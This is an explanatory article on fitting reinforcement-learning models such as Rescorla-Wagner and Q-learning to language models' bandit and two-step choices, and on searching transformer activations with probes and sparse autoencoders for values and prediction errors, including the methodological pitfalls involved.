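# Searching language models' internals for prediction errors and values taken from cognitive model fits

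## Prediction errors, values and the places to look for them in a transformer

Large language models can learn by trial and error within a single prompt. Given a record of which options earned rewards, a model will often shift its next choice towards the better one, although its weights have not changed. Psychologists developed equations for this kind of learning by studying people and animals, and researchers now fit the same equations to the choices of language models. Some then search the network's internal activity for the two central quantities in those equations. A *value* (or Q-value) is a learner's running estimate of the reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. A *prediction error* (or TD error, for "temporal difference") is the gap between what the learner got and what it expected, which the learner uses to adjust the value up or down.

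### Slot machines in text

The simplest task is the *bandit*, after the "one-armed bandit" of the casino. A player chooses again and again among a few slot machines, each of which pays at its own rate, and starts without knowing the rates. The running example of Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, has two machines that pay one point with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. A language model plays this game as a text that keeps growing. A prompt might read:

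> There are two slot machines, B and K. Win as many points as you can.
> Round 1: machine K, 0 points.
> Round 2: machine B, 1 point.
> Round 3: machine B, 1 point.
> Round 4: machine

The model continues with B or K. A script looks up that machine's payoff, adds the result to the record and submits the longer prompt. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, ran five bandit tasks roughly this way on four models, including GPT-4, with 48 to 60 learning rounds per game. They assigned the machines' letters at random and shuffled their order in the prompt, since a model may choose one letter or position more often regardless of payoff.

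The wording of the prompt also affects choices. When the record also stated which machine had done better in each round, the share of best choices during learning rose from 74.6% to 81.5%, but on a later test that put the machines in new pairs, the share fell from 77.1% to 73.4%. A fit to such choices therefore describes a model under one particular prompt.

In a *multi-step task*, an action that earns no reward can still matter because of where it leads. One round might read: "Game 7. You go left. You are in the blue room. You go right. You win 8 points." Going left earned no points, but it led to the blue room, where going right earned 8. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) used a game of this form to study Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*.

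### The learning equations

For bandits the standard learner is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which comes from work on conditioning in the early 1970s. Suppose the player takes action $a$ on trial $t$ and receives reward $r_t$. Then

$$Q_{t+1}(a) = Q_t(a) + \alpha\,[\,r_t - Q_t(a)\,]$$

$Q_t(a)$ is the value of the action before the reward arrives, and the bracket is the prediction error. The learning rate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error is added to the value. With $\alpha = 0.2$, if a machine has a value of 0.5 and then pays 1, its value rises to 0.6. A second win raises it only to 0.68, because the player now expects more and the error is smaller. In the basic version of the rule, the values of the other machines do not change.

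A multi-step task needs a way for the 8 points in the blue room to reach the earlier decision to go left. Q-learning provides one by counting the value of the next state as part of what the player has just received:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - Q(s_t, a_t)$$

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ the action taken there, $s_{t+1}$ the state it leads to, and $\delta_t$ the prediction error. The term with "max" is the value of the best action available in the next state. The discount $\gamma$, again between 0 and 1, sets how much that future value counts now.

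Suppose going left has a value of 5, the best action in the blue room has a value of 8, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The player gets no points on entering the blue room, but the error is $0 + 0.9 \times 8 - 5 = 2.2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value of going left rises to 5.22. If $\gamma$ were 0, that value would fall towards zero no matter how many points the player could get in the blue room. A bandit has no next state, so the middle term drops out and Q-learning reduces to the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

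Values alone do not choose. The usual bridge from values to choices is the *softmax* rule, which gives each action the probability

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

where the sum runs over all available actions. The parameter $\beta$, the inverse temperature, controls how strictly the choices follow the values. For two machines with values 0.7 and 0.3, the better one gets 50% of the choices at $\beta = 0$, about 60% at $\beta = 1$ and about 88% at $\beta = 5$. This $\beta$ is a different thing from the sampling temperature that an experimenter sets when drawing words from a language model. Hayes and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the output deterministic, and still had to estimate $\beta$ from the choices.

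### Fitting the equations to choices

A *behavioural fit* looks for the parameter values under which the equations predict a recorded sequence of choices as well as they can. The researcher runs the artificial learner through the same actions and rewards that the language model went through. Before each choice the learner gives a softmax probability for every option, and the researcher notes the probability of the option that the language model in fact took. The score is the negative log-likelihood,

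$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\sum_t \log p(c_t \mid \text{everything before trial } t)$$

with $c_t$ for the choice on trial $t$. A choice to which the learner gave a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the total, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. Pure guessing between two machines costs 0.69 per choice. An optimiser then adjusts $\alpha$, $\beta$ and any other free parameters to make the total as small as possible. Wilson and Collins advise starting it from many different points, because it can get stuck at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. They also warn against comparing rival models by raw score, since the model with the most parameters will almost always fit its own data best. The remedy is a penalty for extra parameters or a test on choices that the fit has not seen.

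The plain rule is usually not enough to fit language models' choices. In Hayes and colleagues' fits, the learning rate under the standard prompt averaged 0.48 for outcomes that confirmed a choice and 0.17 for outcomes that contradicted it. Hayes and colleagues also needed a bonus for whichever machine the prompt listed first. The bonus averaged 1.18, which would lead a language model to choose the first machine about 76% of the time when two machines have equal values. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) keeps the simple learner, Rescorla-Wagner with softmax, but fits it by a Bayesian method, which returns a range of credible parameter values.

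Suppose the fit is excellent. It still doesn't follow that the language model ever subtracts an expectation from a reward, and a little algebra shows why. Applied $n$ times to the rewards of one machine, from $r_1$ up to the latest, $r_n$, the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives

$$Q_n = \alpha \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} (1-\alpha)^k\, r_{n-k} + (1-\alpha)^n Q_0$$

where $Q_0$ is the starting value. This is just a weighted average of past rewards in which older ones count for less. A system with the whole record in front of it could work out that average directly, without computing a single prediction error. Its choices would be identical to those of the error-driven learner, and no behavioural fit could separate the two. A language model does have the whole record in front of it.

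The same problem arises in real data from people. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets from 594 people who learned by feedback which of several actions went with each stimulus. Psychologists routinely fit such data with reinforcement learning, but a mixture of two other processes did better: a fast working memory that fades and has little room, and a slow habit process that counts how often a person has paired a stimulus with an action, whether or not the action was right. With six stimuli to keep track of, people in most of the datasets no longer avoided mistakes they had already made, whereas a learner driven by prediction errors should still avoid them. In simulated bandit tasks, the habit process performs at chance by itself, but when a working memory steers it towards good options, its choices resemble ordinary value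 learning.

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) compares Q-learning models with a recurrent neural network on a four-option bandit task with 862 participants. The best of many Q-learning variants predicted 60.6% of the choices of held-out participants, while the recurrent network, which could learn what to remember from the past, predicted 68.3% (chance is 25%). Keeping the Q-learner's structure but replacing its equations with small networks raised its accuracy only to 60.8%. A better update rule would therefore not have helped, because the model was limited by its assumption that one running value per action, plus a tendency to repeat or switch, sums up the past.

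*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a program, also for a four-option human bandit task, whose rule for the chosen action looked like an error-driven update. Automatic simplification showed that the rule could just replace the old value with the latest reward. This is the case $\alpha = 1$ in the equation, where the old value cancels out and there is no need to compute an error.

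Standard checks do not reliably catch this. In *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, Nassar and Gold (2013) fitted common reinforcement-learning models to simulated behaviour that contained factors the models left out. The fits could pass the usual goodness-of-fit tests and still return biased parameters. The unequal learning rates found for GPT-4 and other language models of its time may be biased in a similar way. Collins notes that a habit of repeating choices can look like a difference between learning rates, and none of the eight cognitive models that Hayes and colleagues compared had a term for repetition.

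### From dopamine to brain imaging

If behaviour can't settle which computation is at work, the next step is to look inside, which neuroscientists did first. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) used the temporal-difference algorithm, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced to psychology in the early 1980s, to interpret electrode recordings from monkeys. When an untrained monkey gets a drop of juice, its dopamine neurons fire a short burst. After days in which a light always precedes the juice, the neurons fire the burst at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, their firing drops below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

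A prediction error would behave like that, but a signal for reward would not. The error is positive when things go better than expected, zero when they go as expected and negative when they go worse. The paper's equation is the one above, with a value for each moment in time instead of each action. Montague et al. (1996) had set out the theory a year earlier and used it to predict how people would choose in a card game.

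Human volunteers rarely have electrodes in their midbrain, so imaging researchers estimated prediction errors from behaviour. They fitted a learning model to each person's choices, used it to compute a prediction error for every trial, and searched the scans for places where blood-oxygen signals rose and fell with that series. A series used in this way is called a *regressor*. The review *Computational and dynamic models in neuroimaging* treats reward prediction error as perhaps the best example of the approach, with the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, as the main site.

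The results can depend on details of the analysis. In *Policy Adjustment in a Dynamic Economic Game*, the fitted errors matched activity in the ventral putamen (a part of the striatum) on one task. On a second task, the match appeared only after the researchers left out the 25 choices that followed the start and each change in the payoffs. Regressors can also resemble one another, a problem Nathaniel Daw and colleagues faced in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, the 2011 study that introduced the two-step task. They compared errors from simple value learning with errors from a learner that plans with a map of the task. To make the two series less alike, they entered the first error and the difference between the two into the regression, instead of both errors.

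Researchers now disagree about how to interpret dopamine signals. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward* describes recordings from mice in a virtual maze, published in 2019, in which some dopamine neurons responded to visual cues and others to movement or cognitive demands. Daw, who worked on the data, had expected the classic theory to explain them, but it did not. He and others are extending the theory, but critics such as Vijay Namboodiri object that it is flexible enough to fit almost any data.

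### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers, and the network passes it through a stack of *blocks*. Every block reads the vectors, computes something and adds the result back in. The vector that runs through the stack in this way is the *residual stream*. For the token at position $i$, block $\ell$ performs

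$$x_i^{\ell+1} = x_i^{\ell} + f_\ell(x_1^{\ell}, \ldots, x_i^{\ell})$$

where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream as it enters the block and $f_\ell$ is the block's computation. Because each block adds to the stream, information from the input and from all earlier blocks can travel along it, which makes it an obvious place to search. It is also a large one. Llama 3 70B has 80 blocks and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about 655 million numbers in the residual stream alone.

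The formula narrows the search a little, because $f_\ell$ takes in only position $i$ and the positions before it. A prediction error for round 3 of the slot-machine game can therefore exist only from the token that states round 3's payout onwards. Whatever guides the choice in round 4 must be available at the last token before the answer. Any updating has to happen in the model's activity, since the weights stay fixed during the game. In the dopamine theory, the error instead changes the strength of connections between neurons.

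The search repeatedly uses three tools. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a quantity, such as a value, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rebuild activity vectors from a few active components of a large dictionary. Each component is called a *feature*. A *lesion* sets a feature or a unit to zero while the network runs.

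Neuroscience has rough counterparts to these tools, but they give far worse access. An electrode records single cells, and a scanner measures blood flow pooled over a great many. Schultz and colleagues note that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors makes animals slower to learn to press a bar for food. But the drug acts on many cells at once, and no experimenter can replay the same moment in the same animal without it. In a transformer, a researcher can record every number in every block at every token, then run the same prompt again with a single feature set to zero and nothing else altered. Any change in the probabilities of "B" and "K" then comes from that intervention.

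All this requires the network's weights. Hayes and colleagues used GPT-4 through a commercial interface, so they could study only its answers. They examined hidden activity in Gemma 7B, a much smaller model that they could run themselves.

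## Turning a behavioural fit into signals to search for

Fitting a learning model to a language model's choices gives a value and a prediction error for every trial, and a researcher can use these as two regressors to compare with the network's activity. The results depend on decisions made before the search, such as which learning model to fit and which token's activity to pair with each trial.

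### From choices to regressors

Most candidate models are variations on the Rescorla-Wagner rule. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) extends Q-learning with forgetting. One version has a separate learning rate and reward sensitivity for each option, and another adds a second value function, which can capture a habit of repeating the last action. For a language model, the candidates should also include one with a bias towards whichever option the prompt names first. The researcher fits each candidate and keeps the one that best predicts the choices after penalising extra parameters.

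The best-fitting model can still be a poor one, so researchers should also simulate its choices on the same task. If the simulated choices lack a regular pattern found in the real ones, the model is missing something. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* includes this step and fits each payoff scheme separately. Eckstein and colleagues found such a mismatch in people who had just chosen the same option twice. For a given latest reward, these people were more likely to stay if the reward before it had been smaller, as if they expected the rise to continue. The best Q-learning model was more likely to stay if the earlier reward had been larger, because a large earlier reward keeps its running average up.

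Once a model passes, generating the regressors is bookkeeping. Take a single slot machine, a learning rate of 0.5, a starting value of 0 and the rewards 1, 0, 1, 1:

| Round | Value before reward | Reward | Prediction error | Value after reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.8125 |

The two regressors are the value before reward and the prediction error. The errors correlate at 0.92 with the rewards, so a unit that only registered whether the text contained "1 point" or "0 points" would look very much like a prediction-error signal.

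A longer game hardly helps. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, worked out how such series correlate when a payoff distribution stays fixed. It follows from their result that, over many trials, the error correlates with the reward at

$$\rho(\delta, r) = \sqrt{1 - \alpha/2}$$

which is 0.87 for a learning rate of 0.5 and 0.97 for a rate of 0.1. Even at a rate of 1 it is 0.71. With fixed payoffs the expectation soon stops moving much, so the error is the reward minus something close to a constant.

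To distinguish a prediction error signal from a reward signal, a task has to vary what the player expects. The player should sometimes receive five points when it has learned to expect two, an error of +3, and sometimes when it has learned to expect eight, an error of −3. A reward signal would be the same in both cases.

### The two-step task given to Llama

The game that Demircan and colleagues gave to Llama 3 70B does some of this. In each episode, Llama first chose left or right, which led to an "apple" or an "orange" state and always earned 0 points. It then chose left or right again and collected its points, and the episode ended. Rewards and transitions were deterministic. Llama played 100 independent runs of 30 episodes each. A random policy made the choices in the first 7 episodes of each run so that Llama saw enough of the options. After that, the researchers sampled Llama's own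 choices at a temperature of 1.

The task is designed to separate reward from error at the first choice, where the payout is always 0 but the error changes with the value of the state that Llama enters. At the second choice, they separate more slowly, as the learner comes to expect the points. The researchers also ran two variants in which the rewards or the transitions changed halfway through, which produces large errors when the values would otherwise have settled.

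They compared three learners on the standard task: Q-learning, a "myopic" version with the discount set to 0, and a repetition model that predicts an action from how often Llama has already taken it in that state. The negative log-likelihoods were 2729, 2864 and 5745, respectively.

These totals are hard to interpret without the number of choices they cover. Thirty episodes with two choices each, over 100 runs, make 6,000 choices, or 4,600 without the random episodes. Demircan and colleagues do not state which count applies, so the table gives both. The mean probability is the geometric mean, $e^{-\mathrm{NLL}/N}$, where $N$ is the number of choices.

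| Learner | Negative log-likelihood | Mean probability, 6,000 choices | Mean probability, 4,600 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2729 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Myopic | 2864 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Repetition | 5745 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Guessing | 4159 or 3188 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Q-learning beats guessing on either count, though not by a wide margin on the second. If the totals include the random episodes, Q-learning would average about 0.68 or more on Llama's own choices, higher than the 0.63 average, because no learner can predict random choices.

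The gap between Q-learning and the myopic model is small, at 135 points. It was statistically reliable across the 100 runs (t(99) = −3.40, p = 0.001), but that t value implies an average advantage of only about a third of the run-to-run standard deviation. If the differences followed a bell curve, the myopic model would have fitted better in roughly 37 runs.

The whole 135-point gap between the two learners comes from the first choices. The second choice ends the episode, so there is no next state to discount and both learners treat it alike. At the first choice the payout is always 0, so a myopic learner never forms a preference and gives each direction a probability of 0.5. This assumes that values start at zero, that each error updates only the action that produced it, and that both learners use the same softmax. The gap raises the mean probability of the chosen direction from 0.50 to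 0.52 if it is spread over 3,000 first choices, or to 0.53 if it is spread over 2,300.

So there is only weak behavioural evidence for the value of the next state, the term that distinguishes temporal-difference learning from simple reward averaging. The learning rate may be part of the reason. The researchers used a rate of 0.1, at which the cognitive model needs many episodes to pass value back from the second choice to the first. Llama often found the best route within 30 episodes, so it may have learned faster than the cognitive model.

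The repetition model's score of 5745 is worse than guessing. A repetition model with an adjustable strength could not do worse than guessing on the data used to fit it, because the optimiser could set the strength to zero. The score is therefore evidence against one rigid rule, but it doesn't rule out a milder tendency to repeat, which Demircan and colleagues suggest adding to the Q-learning model. They also tested a look-up rule that copies the best episode so far, and it too fitted worse than Q-learning.

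### Settings and the averaging window

Demircan and colleagues list the learning rate (0.1) and the discount (0.99 in all their tasks) as settings rather than as estimates from Llama's choices, so "fitting" is a loose word for what they did. Their description of the model mentions a softmax but no inverse temperature. Using preset values limits the comparison, because a myopic learner with a better learning rate might have closed some of the gap.

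A less obvious setting is the number of transitions the error covers. The textbook error comes from a single transition, but Demircan and colleagues averaged the errors of the last $k$ transitions, reasoning that a transformer can easily draw on several past episodes at once. In the two-step task they used $k = 4$, which spans two episodes' worth of choices. In their other tasks they averaged over the whole history.

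Averaging can change a regressor a great deal, so a feature that matches the averaged series may not match the error in the equation well. In the slot-machine example, replacing each error after the first with the mean of itself and the one before turns 1, −0.5, 0.75, 0.375 into 1, 0.25, 0.125, 0.5625. The correlation with reward drops from 0.92 to 0.40, and the new series correlates at only 0.51 with the original errors. In a long series of independent errors, the latest error correlates with the average of the last $k$ at $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.5 for a window of four. Errors in the two-step task aren't independent, because they shrink as the values settle, so the correlation there is probably higher.

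Demircan and colleagues say they chose a window of four because it "gave a good behavioral and representational fit". Using behavioural fit to choose the window is unobjectionable, but using representational fit is partly circular. A behavioural fit is useful because it specifies which series to search for before anyone looks inside the network. If an analyst tries several windows and keeps one whose errors match the network's activity well, the match will tend to be higher than for a window chosen without looking at that activity, even if the network computes no errors. The best correlation they report, 0.58 for one feature in block 34, therefore reflects some of this selection.

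It is hard to tell how large this problem is. The window is a single whole number with only a handful of plausible values, which limits the room for tuning, and the behavioural fit also supported the choice. An analyst could remove the problem by choosing the window on behaviour alone, or by choosing it on half of the runs and reporting the correlation on the other half.

### Which error belongs to which token

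A regressor has one number per trial, but the network has a vector at every token, so researchers have to decide which tokens to match to each trial's number. In one episode of the two-step task, for example, Llama might go left, find an apple, go right and earn 9 points. The prompt reports each choice as "You pick" followed by the direction, and Demircan and colleagues recorded activity at "pick", just before the action.

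This has two advantages. The network's output at "pick" is the choice itself, so whatever guides the choice must be available there. The word is also always the same, so differences in activity cannot come from the word itself. The researchers give this second reason for a similar decision in another of their tasks.

But at "pick" the network has not yet read the action that follows, let alone its result. The newest error it could hold belongs to the transition before. In the example, the second "pick" comes after going left into the apple state, so the newest error is

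$$0 + 0.99 \max_a Q(\text{apple}, a) - Q(\text{start}, \text{left})$$

At the first "pick" of the next episode, the newest error is 9 minus the value of going right in the apple state.

Code can easily misalign errors and tokens. A script that simulates Q-learning will naturally store the state, action, reward and error of each step in one row. If the analyst matches rows to "pick" tokens in order, each token gets the error that arises a few words later. Activity that correlated with those errors would have to anticipate the outcome, or follow something that changes slowly from step to step, rather than respond to the surprise.

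Demircan and colleagues do not state which pairing they used. Averaging over a window makes the choice matter less, but also makes it harder to infer from the results. Two windows of four transitions, shifted by one step, share three transitions, so their averages would correlate at 0.75 if the errors were independent. A feature that fits one pairing will therefore fit the other nearly as well.

Brain-imaging studies usually separate the value and the prediction error in time. In one of the experiments that Wilson and Niv reanalysed, feedback came five seconds after the choice, and they placed the value at the moment the options appeared and the error at the moment of reward. In a language model, the equivalent would be to look for values at "pick" and for errors at the number of points or the name of the new state. A search at "pick" alone finds an error only if the network carries it forward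 to that token, so finding nothing there doesn't show that the network never computed one.

### How much the parameters matter

If the learning rate is a preset guess, the regressors might be badly off. For prediction errors this turns out to matter surprisingly little. Wilson and Niv derived the correlation between two series that come from the same rewards but different learning rates, $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$. With a fixed payoff distribution and many trials, it is

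$$\rho(\delta, \delta') = \frac{(\alpha + \alpha')\sqrt{(2-\alpha)(2-\alpha')}}{2(\alpha + \alpha' - \alpha\alpha')}$$

for prediction errors and

$$\rho(V, V') = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha\alpha'(2-\alpha)(2-\alpha')}}{\alpha + \alpha' - \alpha\alpha'}$$

for values (their $V$ is the value of a single option). Suppose the true rate is 0.2 and the analyst uses 0.8. The errors still correlate at 0.87 and the values at 0.70. For errors the correlation never falls below about 0.71, however bad the guess.

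Wilson and Niv confirmed this with real scans from 16 people doing a task with fixed payoffs. They tried every learning rate from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For most participants, the log-likelihood of the activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, differed by less than 2 between the best and worst rates.

This robustness helps in locating a signal but can mislead anyone trying to identify what the signal represents, because the errors are robust mainly because they contain the reward. At the formula's extreme, with a learning rate near 0, the learner's expectation barely changes, so its "error" is close to the reward shifted by a constant. If a regressor still works when the learning rate is this wrong, its success can't show whether the signal is a prediction error or a reward.

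When payoffs drift over time, an experimenter has more control over whether errors or values depend more on the learning rate. Wilson and Niv show that this depends on the speed of the drift and its size relative to the trial-to-trial noise. A design that makes one sensitive to the learning rate tends to make the other insensitive. The assumed rate can also change how a signal is interpreted. In a second dataset, with drifting payoffs, the same activity in a region of the prefrontal cortex matched prediction errors when the assumed rate was low and values when it was high.

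There is a way to let the recordings correct the guess. *Cortical and Hippocampal Correlates of Deliberation during Model-Based Decisions for Rewards* adds to each regressor its derivative with respect to the learning rate. For small changes around an assumed rate $\alpha_0$,

$$\delta(\alpha) \approx \delta(\alpha_0) + (\alpha - \alpha_0)\,\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial \alpha}$$

so a regression on both series gives two weights, and the second divided by the first estimates how far the best rate lies from $\alpha_0$. In the slot-machine example the derivative is 0, −1, 0, −0.75. Only rounds 2 and 4 carry any information about small departures from a rate of 0.5. The same regression would work on a transformer's activity, where the measurements contain far less noise than a brain scan.

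Wrong parameters do more harm in comparisons. Katahira and Toyama (2021), in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, simulated two groups of 20 people whose brains responded equally strongly to prediction errors. The groups differed only in their learning rates, 0.2 and 0.4. When the analysis assumed a shared rate of 0.3, the group with the lower rate appeared to have a weaker response (p = 0.039). A study that compared two language models using one preset learning rate would run the same risk.

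Katahira and Toyama also replaced the single error regressor with its two parts, reward and negative value. This is the better test because a true error signal must contain both. With the two regressors, the false group difference nearly tripled, from 0.68 to 1.96 standard deviations, and appeared only in the value part. A bad fit therefore most distorts the part that distinguishes an error from a reward, so an analyst needs accurate parameters to identify a prediction error, though not to get a high correlation.

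### When the fitted learner is the wrong one

These results all assume that the learning model has the right form and only its parameter values are wrong. Katahira and Toyama also simulated people whose values for unchosen options faded with time, then analysed them with a model that lacked forgetting. Among simulated people with strong forgetting, prediction errors from the correct model correlated with the brain signal at 0.667 on average, and those from the incorrect model at 0.619. A researcher who had only the second figure would have no reason to suspect that the model was missing a process.

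The model can also be wrong in a more basic way, by including a prediction error at all. After their recurrent network had beaten the best Q-learning model at predicting human choices, Eckstein and colleagues looked for an interpretable model that could match it. Letting the update depend on the values of the other options raised accuracy to 65.4%, a little over halfway from the Q-learner to the network. A model with a separate memory for the history of rewards and choices closed the gap. It maps each new reward directly onto a value, and the memory adjusts the slope of that mapping. The calculation does not use the option's previous value and contains no prediction error.

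A neuroscientist who searched these people's brains for the prediction errors from the best Q-learning model could easily find a match, even though the better model contains no such quantity. The errors correlate with reward, and something in the brain surely responds to reward. The same could happen with a language model. If a Q-learner gives the language model's choices an average probability of 0.55 or 0.63, a different kind of model could still predict them much better.

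One of Demircan and colleagues' own results points in this direction. They repeated the two-step experiment with Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. Neither played as well as Llama, and the learning models predicted their choices less accurately, but their internal features correlated with the regressors about as strongly as Llama's did. If those features drove the choices as Q-learning describes, we would expect weaker correlations where the behavioural fit is worse. A simpler reading is that the regressors are functions of the actions and rewards in the prompt, so any network that tracks those actions and rewards will contain activity that resembles the regressors, however it chooses.

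## Reading the signals out with linear probes, and what success shows

Once a fit has produced a value and a prediction error for every trial, the simplest way to look for them in the network is to train a linear probe. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activity vector, with weights chosen to bring the sum as close as possible to the value or the error. Probes train quickly and tend to succeed for both signals, but they can also succeed in a network that does no reinforcement learning.

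### Training a probe

Let $x_t$ be the residual stream on trial $t$, at a block and token that the researcher has chosen, and let $y_t$ be the regressor's number for that trial. The probe predicts

$$\hat{y}_t = w^\top x_t + b$$

and ridge regression chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_t \left(y_t - w^\top x_t - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first part adds up the squared misses. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

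The penalty matters because the activity vectors are long. The two-step task that Demircan and colleagues gave to Llama 3 70B has at most 6,000 choices, while each vector has 8,192 numbers. With more weights than trials, an unpenalised probe can normally fit any series perfectly on its training data, even random numbers.

Ridge regression treats some directions in the activity more harshly than others. If the activity varies by a total of $s_j^2$ along its $j$-th principal direction, the penalty multiplies the weight that an unpenalised fit would give that direction by

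$$\frac{s_j^2}{s_j^2 + \lambda}$$

Weights shrink little along directions in which the activity varies a lot, and almost to zero along directions in which it varies little. This suppresses noise, but it can also suppress a real value signal that is weak, so an analyst should try a wide range of $\lambda$.

The target also needs a fixed meaning across runs. If the experimenter assigns letters to the machines at random, as Hayes and colleagues did, "the value of machine K" is undefined in a run without a K. Either the value of the chosen machine or the value of the first-listed machine minus that of the second would work. At the token just before a choice, the difference is the better target, because with two options the softmax depends only on the difference, and the network may never move the two separate values to that token.

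A more flexible probe does not necessarily do better. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compares ridge regression with seven small neural networks for predicting the reward that Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, will earn. Each received activity from layer 19, averaged over ten tokens, plus some measures of the model's uncertainty. The ridge predictions had a correlation of 0.834 with the target, compared with 0.754 to 0.814 for the neural networks, although one network had a slightly smaller average error (0.117 against 0.124). Some work on reasoning models uses nonlinear probes, such as the two-layer value probe in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026).

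### Layers, tokens and whole runs

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers and tokens carry a signal, so they train a separate probe for each combination and map the scores. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) does this for the decision to call an external tool. On the held-out 30% of the data, the probes scored at least 0.4 over broad regions of nearly every model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were highest in late layers and near the end of the text.

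This suggests that a network's next action is easy to decode from many places, which is a problem for anyone looking for values. The action correlates with the values, so a value probe just before the choice may pick up the choice instead. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains two probes at the same token, one to predict the correct answer and the other to predict the model's answer. A similar approach could help in a bandit, with one probe for the value difference and another for the next choice. The analyst could then test the value probe separately on trials where the model chose the first machine and on trials where it chose the second.

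When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers must also choose which token to probe. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a maze drawn in text. They cut its reasoning short at many points and forced it to name a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning (median 0.49 of its length). A probe on the last token before the answer would therefore examine a decision the model had settled much earlier.

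Searching many places also means that the best score will look good partly by chance. Ten candidate tokens in an 80-block model give 800 probes to choose from. The researcher should choose the layer, the token and $\lambda$ on one set of runs and report the score on another. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) does this, with separate data for training, for choosing settings and for the final score.

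All trials from a run should go into the same set, either training or test. With a learning rate of 0.1 and fixed payoffs, a machine's value after one play correlates at 0.9 with its value after the next, and the two prompts share nearly all their text. If a run is split between the sets, a probe can score well just by recognising the run. Because trials within a run are correlated, 60 of them carry much less information than 60 independent observations, so error bars should come from resampling whole runs.

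The usual score is the share of variance that the probe explains in the held-out runs,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average of the regressor. A probe that does worse than always guessing this average gets a negative score.

Probing for the prediction error before the payout appears in the text is a useful check on the whole procedure. The network has no access to the payout at that point, so a probe can predict the coming error only through the expectation, the part of the error that already exists. For a machine whose payoffs are independent and have a fixed average, the expectation accounts for $\alpha/2$ of the error's variance in the long run. At a learning rate of 0.1, a probe on a token before the payout should therefore reach an $R^2$ of at most about 0.05. A much higher score would suggest that trials and tokens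 are misaligned or that the train/test split has leaked.

### Control tasks

In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks what a probe's score, such as 87.8, should be compared with. One answer is the score of a second probe trained on a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019 for probes of grammar. They gave each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the second probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the network's activity should not encode them, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. The first probe's *selectivity* is its score minus the second probe's. Linear probes tended to be selective, but nonlinear probes often scored well on both tasks, so their high accuracy may have come partly from memorising.

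Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and are less clearly extended to other properties. In a bandit task, the probed word may be the same on every trial, so the probe has no words to memorise. A closer equivalent would pair the activity from each run with the value series from a different run. Activity and values both drift slowly over a run, and this drift alone can produce a match. Shuffling individual trials would be too easy a control because it breaks up the drift, whereas swapping the series keeps the drift and removes only the link to the rewards in the prompt.

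Another control is to run the same prompts through a network with random weights. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from such networks. The same could happen with rewards, because attention (the operation that passes information between tokens) can spread almost evenly over the earlier text in an untrained transformer. Its output would then contain a rough average of the earlier tokens, which would reflect how often "1 point" occurred.

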